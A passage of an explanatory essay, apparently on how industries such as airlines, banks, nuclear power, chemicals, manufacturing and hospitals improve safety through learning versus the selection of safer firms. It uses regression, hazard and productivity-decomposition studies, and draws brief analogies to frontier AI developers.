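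This pattern is easy to find after a disaster. Engineers routinely accept small deviations, usually correctly, and the cases where nothing fails are rarely written about. The two shuttle losses show how normalization can lead to disaster, but we can't infer from them how often accepted deviations do.

### What airlines learn from

Researchers can study near misses in larger numbers in the airline industry. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) used data on US commercial airlines from 1990 to 2007 and separated obviously dangerous near misses from those without clear warnings of significant danger.

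The first group consisted of kinds of events that had caused accidents before. Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren't Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016) mentions a fire on board and ice on the wings. The second group consisted of more ordinary events. The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline 'near misses' could improve safety* lists a crew member becoming incapacitated, faulty cockpit displays, poor handling while slowing down on the runway, congestion on the taxiway and false alarms.

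The study used fixed-effects Poisson regressions, which suit counts of rare events and compare each airline with itself over time. For this question such a model looks roughly like

$$E[A_{it}] = \exp(\alpha_i + \beta_1 O_{it} + \beta_2 V_{it} + \beta_3 N_{it} + \beta_4 H_{it} + \dots)$$

where $A_{it}$ is the number of accidents airline $i$ has in period $t$, and $\alpha_i$ is a constant for that airline. The other terms count past events: the airline's own accidents ($O$), accidents at other airlines ($V$), near misses with obvious danger ($N$) and near misses without it ($H$). A negative coefficient means that more past events of that kind go with fewer accidents later.

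Airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses in which it wasn't.

Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* reports that airlines learn from a near miss only if it fits a category the industry already recognizes and people know that events in that category have caused accidents. So airlines seem to use near misses mainly to improve at preventing accidents they already know about. A new type of accident would have to happen once before airlines learned from its near misses.

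The researchers illustrate the danger of this with Southwest Flight 1455. In March 2000 its pilots came in steeply and too fast for a short runway at Burbank, California. The plane went through a 14-foot metal blast fence, crossed a street and stopped near a gas station. Pilots had made such approaches before without trouble, so the technique seemed to work. Investigators thought the accident would probably not have happened on a longer runway.

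Airlines have far more minor deviations than they can investigate. In a press release that The Daily Universe quotes, Madsen cites studies finding that crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68% of commercial flights. Airlines have to choose which events to investigate, and choosing the types that have killed people before is a defensible way to do it.

Even good data on near misses can be hard to interpret. In one month, surveillance equipment at four US airports recorded 40 occasions when aircraft on the ground came within three seconds of a possible collision, though none collided. Based on Georgetown University's counts, this happened about 5 times per 100,000 encounters between aircraft at New York's Kennedy airport, 8 times at Atlanta, 9 at Minneapolis and 30 at Memphis. Memphis could be the most dangerous of the four, or its controllers could be unusually good at moving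 aircraft close together. Its high rate could also be due to chance, since it had only five such events. The university also reports that near collisions were 31% more common at Atlanta than at Minneapolis, but they were slightly less common per encounter, so the ranking depends on how the rate is calculated.

### Whether the airline result is a statistical artifact

*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* criticized a regression that finds learning in random data when it includes running totals of past successes and failures. The airline study may have the same fault, depending on how it counted past events. Its abstract gives the type of regression but not whether the counts run from the start of the data or cover only recent years. Counting over a short window would avoid most of the problem, but a Poisson model with running totals would still have it.

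If the study did use running totals, its finding about an airline's own accidents would be the most doubtful of the four. A running total of accidents includes the same events that the regression predicts, so comparing each airline with its own average can produce a negative relation by arithmetic alone. Near misses and other airlines' accidents are different events, so running totals of them don't create this problem in the same way.

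Flying became safer between 1990 and 2007, and a running total can only rise, so almost any growing total will appear to reduce accidents unless the model accounts for the general trend. The total of near misses without obvious danger also grew, but it showed no such effect. The contrast between near misses with and without obvious danger is therefore harder to dismiss than any single coefficient, though it could still arise if one kind was much more common or more consistently reported.

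The researchers treat the absence of improvement after ordinary near misses as a missed opportunity, but there may have been little to learn. If a false alarm in the cockpit has very little to do with the next accident, an airline that studied every one would do more work without becoming safer. The regression can't show whether airlines ignored useful lessons or had none to learn. Burbank is a good argument that they ignored lessons, but it is one accident, and the researchers picked it knowing how it ended.

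### Learning from banks that failed or nearly failed

The airlines' response to accidents at other companies is one of the better signs that learning can spread through an industry. Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious Learning from the Failures and Near-Failures of Others*, looked for such learning in US commercial banking, where hundreds of institutions failed in the 1980s and early 1990s. They also counted near failures, in which a bank came close to collapse and recovered, and found that failures and near failures could both help other banks survive.

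Banks may learn more from a competitor that recovers than from one that closes. The recovered bank still has managers who can describe what went wrong and how they responded, and competitors can watch whether the fix lasts. From a bank that closes, they can learn what to avoid, but not what would have saved it.

Banks may survive better after a wave of failures for reasons other than learning. The weakest banks have gone, so the remaining ones are stronger on average, which is selection in the sense used here. Survivors also gain customers. Regulation can tighten too, as in 1991, when Congress required regulators to step in earlier if a bank ran short of capital. Statistical controls can remove some of these effects, but probably not all.

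Near failures help to separate these explanations. When a bank recovers, no weak bank leaves the industry and no customers have to find a new bank, so neither effect can explain why other banks do better afterwards, though stricter supervision still could. It's also less clear with banks than with airlines what the improvement is, since a bank can survive through prudence or through luck in its local economy.

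### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The American nuclear industry is the best-known case of firms organizing to learn from one another, which they did after failing to learn from a near miss. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, but the reactor was running at low power, so no harm resulted. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor warned colleagues in a memo that the same event at full power could have damaged the core, but the company did not pass a clear warning to other plants. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at a reactor of similar design at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators also cut back the cooling water, and part of the core melted.

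The industry responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a body that inspects its own members. By the end of 1980, every US utility that was running or building a nuclear plant belonged to it. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) reports that INPO had more than 400 employees and an annual budget of $44 million by 1985. INPO circulated reports of what had gone wrong at members' plants; Three Mile Island had lacked such reports. It also sent teams to evaluate each plant, accredited training programs, and helped with equipment that kept failing.

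At the same time, the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required better control rooms and more training, inspected more often, and demanded more detailed reports. In the late 1980s it kept several plants shut for years because it considered them unsafe. The two bodies changed training the most. US utilities had 12 full-scale control room simulators in 1979 and 71 in 1988. In the decade after the accident, the number of training staff grew eightfold, while the number of plants grew by only two thirds.

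Core meltdowns are too rare to show whether any of this worked, so David and colleagues looked at unplanned outages, in which a plant has to stop because something has gone wrong. More than 70% of these begin with a scram, a rapid shutdown in which the control rods drop into the core. A scram at higher power puts great stress on the equipment and tests safety systems that might fail, so fewer scrams should mean fewer chances of a serious accident.

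They followed the 47 larger plants that were already operating commercially at the start of 1976, through 5,349 periods of continuous operation ending in 1991. Simply counting outages per year would have been misleading, because plants spent more time out of service after the accident, and a plant that isn't running can't have an unplanned outage. The risk also varies within each run. It is high just after a restart, then falls and levels off, and rises again if the run goes on for long. They therefore estimated the risk at each moment with a proportional hazards model,

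$$h(t) = \lambda_0(t)\,\exp(\alpha_{kj} + x\beta)$$

in which $t$ is the time since the plant restarted and $\lambda_0(t)$ is the pattern of risk that all plants share. The term $\alpha_{kj}$ raises or lowers that pattern for plant $k$ in period $j$, and $x$ covers circumstances such as the time since refueling and the length of the last outage. Comparing the average $\alpha$ in two periods gives the change in risk while plants are running, other things being equal.

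| | 1976–79 | 1980–85 | 1986–91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average run before an outage, in days | 26 | 33 | 53 |
| Outages caused by operator error | 9.9% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| Risk of an unplanned outage (1976–79 = 1) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.51 |

By the last period the risk had fallen by almost half (95% confidence interval 44% to 54%). The total number of cases fell, and operator error accounted for a smaller share of them, as one would expect if the training had worked.

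Most of the improvement came after 1985, more than five years after the accident. Building simulators and retraining whole crews takes time.

The plants that started with the highest risk improved most. Palisades in Michigan went from more than twice the average risk to slightly below the old average. Some of this is regression to the mean, but that can't explain why the average for all plants halved. The estimated risk fell at all but three of the plants with figures for both periods. Two of those three, Oyster Creek and the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, belonged to General Public Utilities, the company that had suffered the accident. It would be unfair to make much of this, because both had been among the safest plants by this measure and had little room to improve, and neither increase was statistically significant. But the results do show that the rest of the industry improved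 without having had the accident itself.

These figures are unusually clear evidence of learning rather than selection, because the gain came from existing plants getting better. The researchers followed the same 47 plants throughout, so new and better plants can't explain the result, and only one of the 47 had no operating runs in the last period. Electric utilities were also regional monopolies at the time, so their customers could not switch to a safer company.

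It is less clear who deserves the credit. David and colleagues say the improvement followed efforts led by the NRC. But INPO, the NRC and the utilities all acted in the same years, and every utility joined INPO, so there were no non-members to compare with members. State commissions also became less willing to let utilities charge customers for certain costs, which gave the utilities another reason to keep plants running.

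One weakness of the scram count is that INPO and the NRC both explicitly pressed plants to lower it, and managers find ways to improve a number that inspectors watch. A plant could reduce scrams by maintaining its pumps or by being slower to shut down when something looked wrong. The drop in outages from operator error makes maintenance seem the more likely explanation, but outage figures can't rule out slower shutdowns.

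### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

The chemical industry also organized itself after a disaster. In December 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, and public trust in the whole industry fell. In the late 1980s the US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made a program called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members promised to follow principles and codes of practice on matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning.

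King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the pledge chemical companies made under the Responsible Care program reduced their pollution. They used the US Toxics Release Inventory from 1987 to 1996, weighted chemicals by toxicity, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Members tended to pollute more than comparable non-members, and they also improved more slowly after the program began.

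The second result is more damaging because companies that start out dirtier usually have cheaper ways to clean up, so members should have improved faster even without a program. Companies' own circumstances could still explain part of the gap, since they chose whether to belong to the association. King and Lenox attribute the gap to opportunism. Members could enjoy the better reputation the program gave them without paying for the work behind it, because the association let them report their own progress and had not expelled anyone for falling short.

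*Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that Responsible Care did, however, substantially reduce accidents at members' plants. This is compatible with the pollution result because firms have different incentives in the two cases. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and may kill its own workers, so a firm has reasons to adopt a good safety code even if nobody checks. Most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. Responsible Care seems to have worked better where members already wanted what it asked of them, so calling the whole program a failure is too simple.

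### Why one industry body did better than the other

INPO and Responsible Care both began after a disaster and depended on firms agreeing to hold themselves to a standard. The two differed in how much each firm stood to lose from another's mistakes.

After Three Mile Island, nuclear utilities had good reason to believe that one more meltdown anywhere in the country could close all their plants. Even a careful utility therefore had a direct interest in making the industry's worst-run plant safer, and it gained nothing by keeping a safety method to itself. Bhopal had shown that chemical companies shared a reputation too, but they make thousands of different products, and a leak at one plant rarely threatens to shut the others. They also compete for customers, which the utilities did not.

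INPO also differed from Responsible Care in sending its own teams to inspect plants, so a utility could not simply declare that it had improved. In the years that King and Lenox studied, Responsible Care relied mostly on what companies reported about themselves. When companies report on themselves, an honest member that reports a problem looks worse than a careless one that doesn't look for any.

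INPO's inspections also had consequences. The national commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which held INPO up as a model for the oil industry, reported that INPO graded each plant and announced the grades at a meeting of the utilities' chief executives. The grades affected what a utility paid for insurance. INPO also had the backing of the NRC, which could close a plant and had shown that it would. The chemical association could in principle expel a member, but it would have lost the member's dues, and the member could have kept making chemicals.

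These three differences occurred together, so the comparison can't show which mattered most, or whether INPO would have achieved much without the regulator behind it. The evidence is also uneven because the nuclear study compares plants before and after an accident, while the chemical study compares members with non-members. A before-and-after comparison might have made Responsible Care look better, because emissions were falling across the industry.

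Frontier AI developers face some of the same shared risk as nuclear companies, since a disaster caused by one company's model could bring restrictions on all of them. But they also compete for the same customers, as chemical companies do. A developer that tells its rivals how its safeguards failed may help them make their own models safer, but may also give them an argument to use against it when selling to customers.

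## Improvement when weaker firms shrink or close

The nuclear plants improved while hardly any closed, but in most industries firms regularly open, close and take customers from one another. Economists have methods for measuring how much of an industry's improvement comes from this turnover and how much comes from individual firms improving. They have applied these methods mainly to productivity (output for a given amount of labor and other inputs), but the arithmetic works just as well for incident rates.

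### Dividing up the change

Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, compared several formulas for doing this. The one they call method 2 is

$$\Delta P = \sum_{i\in C}\bar s_i\,\Delta p_i + \sum_{i\in C}(\bar p_i-\bar P)\,\Delta s_i + \left[\sum_{i\in N}s_{i2}(p_{i2}-\bar P)-\sum_{i\in X}s_{i1}(p_{i1}-\bar P)\right]$$

Here $s_i$ is a firm's share of the market, $p_i$ is its productivity (or its incident rate), and $P$ is the industry average, in which larger firms count for more. The subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the two years, $\Delta$ is the change between them, and a bar marks the average over the two years. $C$ is the set of firms operating in both years, $N$ is the set of newcomers, and $X$ is the set of firms that closed.

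The first sum, the within-firm effect, adds up the continuing firms' own changes, each multiplied by the firm's average market share. The second, the between-firm effect, multiplies each continuing firm's change in share by its difference from the industry average. For incident rates, this sum is negative, which means an improvement, if safe firms gain share and dangerous ones lose it. The bracket is the net entry effect. The average improves when a better-than-average firm enters or a worse-than-average firm closes.

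Take an invented industry with these incident rates per million tasks:

| Firm | Share, year 1 | Rate, year 1 | Share, year 2 | Rate, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 10 | 0.6 | 8 |
| B | 0.3 | 20 | 0.2 | 18 |
| C | 0.2 | 30 | closed | |
| D | not yet open | | 0.2 | 12 |
| Industry average | | 17 | | 10.8 |

The average of the two industry figures is 13.9, so the three effects are

$$\text{Within} = 0.55(-2) + 0.25(-2) = -1.6$$

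$$\text{Between} = (9-13.9)(0.1) + (19-13.9)(-0.1) = -1.0$$

$$\text{Net entry} = 0.2(12-13.9) - 0.2(30-13.9) = -3.6$$

Together they add up to the fall of 6.2. C's closure contributes more than half (3.22), and the two continuing firms' own improvement contributes about a quarter.

The net entry effect can include learning as well as selection. If D opened with a rate of 25 and learned to lower it to 12 before year 2, the formula would count all of that improvement as net entry, because D has no figure for year 1. New factories do learn after they open. Foster and colleagues found that US plants that opened between 1972 and 1977, and were still running in 1987, started out about 1.7% less productive than established plants. Ten years later they were about 1.8% more productive.

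### Factories, repair shops and stores

Foster and colleagues applied the formula to US manufacturing plants from 1977 to 1987, using the government's census of manufacturers. Productivity in the average industry rose by about 10% over the decade, counting labor, capital and materials as inputs. Improvement within continuing plants accounted for 65% of the rise, shifts of output between them for 10%, and net entry for 25%.

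Plants that closed between 1977 and 1987 made 22% of output in 1977, and plants that opened in that period made 21% of output in 1987. On a scale where the continuing plants' average productivity in 1977 is 1.00, the plants that later closed averaged 0.96 that year. By 1987 the continuing plants averaged 1.10 and the new ones 1.09. So the new plants were much more productive than the ones they replaced, but no more productive than the continuing plants.

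Steel mills changed a great deal without closing. By Foster and colleagues' other main formula, method 1, continuing mills' own improvement accounted for 93% of the industry's growth in output per hour, even though small, efficient mini-mills were taking business from the big traditional mills in these years. Many of the continuing mills had retooled and shrunk. The average steelworker's mill had 7,000 workers in 1980 and 4,000 by 1985.

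Auto repair shops showed the opposite pattern. Between 1987 and 1992, output per worker rose by 2.4%, and net entry contributed 2.7 percentage points, more than the whole increase. Continuing shops, taken together, pulled the average down slightly. Closing shops had been around 15% less productive than those that stayed open, while new shops were only about 7% less productive. The researchers call these results exploratory because hardly anyone had used the data before. But the results fit the industry, since most repair shops have fewer than ten employees and are much easier to open or close than a steel mill.

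Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2006), in *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector*, found that virtually all of the growth in retail labor productivity in the 1990s came from new stores displacing much less productive ones that closed. This growth did not come only from firms replacing their competitors, because much of the shift between stores took place inside the same firms, according to an earlier version of the study, *The Link Between Aggregate and Micro Productivity Growth* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan, 2002).

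When a chain closes a dingy store and opens a better one across town, the firm survives and becomes more productive. This is net entry in store-level data, but much of it is a within-firm effect in firm-level data. The chain may well have learned from the old store what to do differently in the new one. The retail result is therefore good evidence that old stores rarely improve much, but weaker evidence that firms don't. The same difficulty arises when an AI developer retires one model and releases a safer one.

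These percentages may not apply directly to safety. A wasteful factory loses money through its own waste, but much of the harm from incidents falls on other people, as with the chemical companies' emissions, so an unsafe firm may survive where an inefficient one would not. Selection could therefore matter less for safety than for productivity. It could also matter more, if a regulator closes dangerous firms that customers would have kept using.

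### Working backward from job changes

The formula requires data on each plant's output and inputs, which are hard to get outside manufacturing. In *How Destructive is Innovation?*, Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow (2016) set out to cover all private US business outside farming, using mainly job counts. They wanted to know how much productivity growth comes from firms improving their own products and how much from creative destruction, in which a firm improves on a competitor's product and takes over that product's market.

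They couldn't see the products, so they built a model of how each kind of improvement would affect employment. In the model, a firm's workforce $L_f$ depends on how many products it makes and how good each one is:

$$L_f \propto \sum_{j} q_j^{\sigma-1}$$

where $q_j$ is the quality of product $j$ and $\sigma$ measures how readily customers switch between products. They set $\sigma$ at 4. An improvement of 7.5% in quality, which is typical in their estimates for 1983–93, then makes a product's workforce about 24% larger than it would have been. But a firm that takes over a competitor's product gains the product's whole workforce, and the competitor loses it. Own improvements should therefore show up as many small changes in employment, and creative destruction as a few very large ones, including closures. NBER's *Does Creative Destruction Really Drive Economic Growth?*, a summary from the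 National Bureau of Economic Research, compares a retailer upgrading an outlet with one that opens a new store and drives out a competitor.

The job records contain more small changes than creative destruction alone would produce. In 1983–93, about a third of all new jobs were at firms that had less than tripled in size over five years. Creative destruction alone doesn't explain the closure rates either. In the simplest version of the model, a firm with 16 products closes only if competitors take all 16, so large firms should almost never close. Large firms in the data were about 16 times the size of small ones, yet about 6% of them closed each year, compared with 8% of small ones. But if firms only improved their own products, none would close. The researchers therefore looked for the mixture of the two processes that best reproduced the records.

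Their estimates changed somewhat between the 2016 working paper and a 2018 revision, which moved the first period and fitted the model to more facts, including the closure rates:

| Version | Period | Own improvements | Creative destruction | New kinds of product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1976–86 | 65% | 27% | 8% |
| 2016 | 2003–13 | 77% | 19% | 4% |
| 2018 | 1983–93 | 59% | 28% | 13% |
| 2018 | 2003–13 | 73% | 23% | 5% |

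In both versions, firms' own improvements matter most, and they matter more in the later period. One reason is that young firms employed a smaller share of workers. In the 2016 version, the share at firms less than five years old fell from 22% in the first period to 15% in the second.

The 65% figure appears both here and in the manufacturing study by coincidence. Foster and colleagues' figure covers everything that raised productivity inside a continuing plant. When an established firm takes over a competitor's product, Garcia-Macia and colleagues count that as creative destruction, even though the firm has also become better at something. Their figure for creative destruction therefore includes improvement within firms and does not measure selection in the sense used here.

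The split also depends heavily on the model, which assumes that improvements to a firm's own products are as large on average as improvements that displace a competitor's. The split therefore mostly reflects how often each kind happens. In the 2018 revision, Garcia-Macia and colleagues estimated that owners improved 69% of products in a five-year period in 1983–93, and competitors took over the other 31%. If displacing a competitor usually requires a larger improvement, the model understates creative destruction's share of growth. The model also treats every change in a firm's employment relative to its industry as a result of innovation, although firms shrink for other reasons, such as the death of an owner.

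Their own checks show how much the measure of job changes can affect the results. When they replaced job counts with the job changes implied by manufacturing productivity figures, creative destruction accounted for 49% of growth in 2003–13 and own improvements for 41%. When they used job changes over one year instead of five, creative destruction's share was 11%. That range is too wide to rely on the exact figure of 23%, or even to be sure that own improvements contributed the most.

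They also ran the model on information and communications technology alone, the sector closest to AI. Creative destruction accounted for 17% of the sector's growth in 1983–93, 36% in 1993–2003 and 15% in the following decade. Productivity was growing more than twice as fast in 1993–2003 as in the decade before, so competitors may be more likely to displace established firms while a technology is advancing quickly. The researchers warn that the method suits this sector poorly, because it assumes steady growth within each decade.

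Klenow and Li (2020), in *Innovative Growth Accounting*, studied the same part of the economy from 1982 to 2013 and found a much larger role for young firms. Firms up to five years old produced almost half of productivity growth, three times their share of employment. Large established firms had a quarter of employment but produced only a tenth of growth. Klenow and Li agree that most growth comes from firms improving their own products, which is consistent with these results because young firms can also improve what they already sell.

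The two studies disagree about how much young firms contribute. In Garcia-Macia and colleagues' revision, firms less than five years old contributed 32% of growth in 1983–93 and 21% in 2003–13. The age groups differ slightly between the studies, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Klenow worked on both studies and the periods are nearly identical, so most of the difference probably comes from the method.

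### Why the answers differ

In the earlier studies that Foster and colleagues reviewed, plants' own improvement accounted for between 23% and 100% of productivity growth when researchers counted all inputs. The studies covered different countries and industries, which may explain some of the range, but researchers can also get quite different answers for a single industry.

The measured effect of net entry depends heavily on the length of the period studied. Among US manufacturing plants, those that had opened within the past year had about 1% of employment, while those that had opened within the past ten years had 26%. Net entry can therefore contribute little to improvement in a single year, however good the new plants are. Over a decade, the newcomers also have time to learn, and the weakest of them close. For this reason alone, an annual study of frontier AI developers would probably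 find almost no net entry effect, and we could infer little from it about the next ten years.

Measured by method 2 over five-year periods, plants' own improvement accounted for about 80% of manufacturing growth when business was good and about 50% in downturns. Recessions close weak plants and shrink others. They also leave surviving plants with idle machines, which makes those plants look less productive than they are.

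The results depend on the formula, even for the same plants and years. Method 1 weights each plant's improvement by its share in the first year only, and has a separate term for plants that both improved and grew. For manufacturing in 1977–87, it gives 48% within, −8% between, 34% for the separate term and 26% for net entry. The 34% is hard to classify because if a firm becomes safer and wins customers as a result, the industry gains from both learning and selection. Method 2 divides that gain between the two.

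Foster and colleagues prefer method 1 in principle, but it is more sensitive to errors in the data. Suppose someone counts too many tasks for firm A in year 1. A's share then looks too large and its incident rate too low. As a result, A seems to get worse by year 2, and method 1 gives this false worsening extra weight. Method 2 reduces the problem by averaging the shares over both years.

Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, found a more serious fault in both formulas. If all firms in an industry are identical and improve at the same speed, replacing a fifth of them with identical new firms doesn't affect the industry's improvement. But method 2 attributes a fifth of that improvement to net entry, because it compares new and closed firms with an average taken over both years. New firms look better than this average, and closed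 firms look worse, only because the industry improved between the two years.

Their remedy is to compare each group with the surviving firms in the same year:

$$\Delta P = (P_{S2}-P_{S1}) + s_{N2}(P_{N2}-P_{S2}) + s_{X1}(P_{S1}-P_{X1})$$

where $P_S$, $P_N$ and $P_X$ are the averages for survivors, newcomers and closed firms, and $s_N$ and $s_X$ are the market shares of the last two groups. In the invented industry, the survivors A and B go from an average of 13.75 to 10.5, which contributes 3.25 of the fall. C's closure contributes another 3.25. D, with a rate of 12, is now more dangerous than the average survivor, so its arrival raises the industry's rate by 0.3. Under method 2, the same newcomer counted as a small improvement.

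Melitz and Polanec applied the formulas to Slovenian manufacturing from 1995 to 2000, when the country was moving to a market economy and output per worker rose by about half. Net entry accounts for 31% of the five-year gain under Method 2 and 11% under their own formula. The difference between the two results was much smaller over a single year, when the survivors had had less time to improve.

The same correction would probably reduce net entry's share of growth in American manufacturing. With the rounded averages that Foster and colleagues published, method 2 puts that share at about 26%, close to the 25% they reported. Melitz and Polanec's formula puts it at about 6%, give or take a few points for rounding, because the new plants were no better than the survivors and the closed ones had been only slightly worse. The repair shops' result would change less, because the fault comes from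 survivors improving and the surviving shops had barely improved.

But 6% may be too low. Melitz and Polanec's formula in effect assumes that the closed plants would have kept pace with the survivors if they had stayed open. If they would instead have stayed at their 1977 level, replacing them accounts for about 27% of the decade's growth. Replacement's contribution therefore depends on how fast the closed plants would have learned, which nobody can observe.

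## Whether markets remove unsafe firms

Much of the harm from incidents falls on other people, so competition removes an unsafe firm only if the firm bears enough of the cost. Customers can impose that cost only if firms differ in safety and buyers can see the difference and switch to a safer firm. The careless firm must also lose more from their departure than it saved by being careless.

### Why passengers can't choose the safer airline

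The economist Ian Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, works through the airline's side of this. Let $S$ be the probability that a flight does not crash, $e(S)$ what the airline spends per flight on preventing crashes, and $D$ what a crash costs the airline. Its expected safety cost per flight is

$$ESC(S) = e(S) + (1-S)D$$

This cost is lowest where $e'(S) = D$, the point at which a little more safety costs as much as it saves. An airline has no reason to be less safe than that, and it has a reason to be safer only if passengers will pay for it. $D$ includes the wrecked plane, compensation, higher insurance premiums and the loss of passengers who stay away afterwards. It excludes any harm that the airline doesn't have to pay for.

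Suppose an airline (the figures are invented) operates 100,000 flights a year and crashes once in 2 million flights. It cuts maintenance, which saves $10 a flight, or $1 million a year. The cut also doubles the risk of a crash to one in a million flights. On average the airline will have one extra crash every 20 years, so the cut saves money unless a crash costs the airline more than $20 million.

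Passengers who knew about the cut would leave. With 100 people on board, it saves 10 cents per passenger and raises each one's chance of dying by one in two million. Nearly everybody who has the money would pay more than $200,000 to avoid certain death, so they should prefer the safer airline at 10 cents more.

But passengers have almost no way of knowing which airlines are careless. Over ten years, the careless airline has a 37% chance of no crash, while an airline that kept up its maintenance has a 39% chance of at least one. Savage adds that many crashes have such odd causes that passengers can't tell whether to blame the airline, and that airlines consider it unseemly to advertise their safety records. Bad service isn't a reliable warning either. One study of nine major US airlines in the 1990s found no link between service complaints and safety problems, though a second study found one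 among 21 regional airlines.

An airline has little reason to pay for extra safety if it can't show passengers that it is safer. Savage thinks this helps explain why most mainstream American airlines have statistically indistinguishable safety records. Regulators' minimum standards probably also narrow the differences between airlines, and crashes are so rare that the statistics could miss real differences.

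However, an airline can skimp on safety without anyone noticing and keep charging the same fares. The temptation is greatest for an airline close to bankruptcy, because it saves money immediately and any crash may happen after it has closed. So competition may make a failing airline more dangerous before driving it out of business.

### What a crash costs an airline

Some passengers do stay away after a crash, but not for long. Insurance covers most of an airline's direct costs but not the lost demand, so Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, tested whether lost demand could discipline unsafe airlines. They found little or no effect on demand before the US deregulated its airlines in 1978, and only weak signs of one after more recent crashes. Savage puts their estimate at 10% to 15% of one month's traffic. (An airline may cut its fares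 after a crash to win passengers back, which would hide part of the loss.)

The effect in Taiwan was larger. Savage cites a study of crashes there between 1981 and 1999, which found that an airline's monthly traffic fell by about 22% for two and a half months, on average, after a crash. But other airlines also temporarily lost about 5% of their traffic. Selection requires frightened passengers to switch to a safer airline, and many seem to have stopped flying instead.

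Share prices offer a broader measure, since they should reflect everything investors expect a crash to cost the company. Borenstein and Zimmerman found losses that were statistically significant but small compared with the accident's total cost to society. Moses and Savage, in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, put the average loss in share value at $4.5 million, compared with about $40 million in lost demand for an average-sized jet airline. These figures are hard to reconcile, because an airline saves very little when a seat is empty. Perhaps investors expected many passengers to postpone their trips rather than cancel them, or perhaps the uncertain estimate of lost demand is too high.

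In a study published in 1989, Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney examined whether the stock market's reaction to an airline crash depends on who was at fault. *The Flight from Equity* (1988), an article in the American Enterprise Institute's magazine *Regulation*, describes an early version covering 56 fatal crashes of US airliners between 1964 and 1979. After the 31 crashes caused by pilot error, the airline lost an average of 2.4% of its share value, or $7.3 million. The market did not react to the other 25. Higher insurance premiums explained about a third of the loss, and Mitchell and Maloney attributed the rest to lost business and goodwill.

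This is the best evidence that the market treats careless airlines differently from unlucky ones, although the part attributed to customers is only what was left after subtracting insurance. The magazine article, from a think tank that generally favors free markets, presents this evidence as a sign that market sanctions reinforce government safety rules. In *Market forces and airline safety*, Scheraga and Ornstein also found large share-price movements after accidents, but they think these reflect short-term investing in airline shares and give airlines no direct reason to become safer.

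A later study of 138 accidents between 1962 and 2003 found that an airline's stock fell about 2.8% on the first full business day after a major crash, according to Salon's *An American Airlines jet crashed but the company's stock didn't* (2025). An airline that loses 2% or 3% of its value is still far from closing. Whether the loss is enough to deter carelessness depends on how much the airline had saved by being careless, and none of these studies measured that. However, Savage mentions airlines with notoriously bad records that had to shrink or close, so passengers may notice the very worst ones.

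### Where heart attack patients go

The evidence for selection is stronger for hospitals than for airlines, even though a person having a heart attack does not shop around. Chandra, Finkelstein and colleagues (2016), in *Health Care Exceptionalism?*, used the records of older Americans insured through Medicare, a federal program, to calculate the share of each hospital's heart attack patients who were still alive after 30 days, adjusted for how ill the patients had been. The average was 82%. A hospital with a survival rate one percentage point higher than others in its region had 17% more heart attack patients, and its patient numbers grew by 1.5 percentage points more between 2008 and 2010.

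This doesn't show that anyone was choosing the better hospital. Large hospitals may save more patients because they get more practice, or the better hospitals may be in growing cities where everyone goes to the nearest one. The researchers therefore compared patients who arrived through the emergency department with patients whom another hospital had stabilized and then transferred.

| Heart attack patients | Emergency | Transferred |
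|---|---|---|
| Median distance from home | 5 miles | 34 miles |
| Treated at the nearest hospital | 52% | 3% |
| Extra patients per point of survival | 14% | 43% |
| Extra growth per point of survival, 2008–10 | 0.6 points | 7.3 points |

Practice alone can't explain why the link is so much stronger among patients who had time to choose. For emergency patients, the link with growth isn't statistically different from zero. When the researchers also reassigned every patient, on paper, to the nearest hospital, the link between survival and size shrank to about an eighth of its original strength, and the link with growth was no longer statistically significant.

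These patients had advantages that airline passengers lack. A clinician at the first hospital typically judges whether a transfer would help, and medical guidelines recommend sending some patients to a hospital that can perform angioplasty, which reopens a blocked artery. Medicare patients also pay little or nothing extra for a better hospital. Patients' own impressions seem to have been a poor guide, since hospitals with higher satisfaction scores had, if anything, fewer patients.

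Between 1996 and 2008, 30-day survival after a heart attack rose by 3.9 percentage points. Chandra and colleagues divided this rise into its sources, using a version of the formula that economists apply to factories. Improvement within hospitals accounted for 77% of the rise and shifts of patients between hospitals for 23%.

Of the 23% due to shifting patients, 16 points came from hospitals that both improved and grew, which mixes learning with selection. Patients moving to hospitals that were already better in 1996 contributed nothing. New hospitals contributed 5 points and closures 2, but both figures include hospitals that only rose above or fell below the study's minimum number of patients. So hospitals that improved also gained patients, which is a reward for learning, but the replacement of bad hospitals by good ones contributed very little. The share due to shifting patients was smaller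 for heart failure (18%) and pneumonia (6%).

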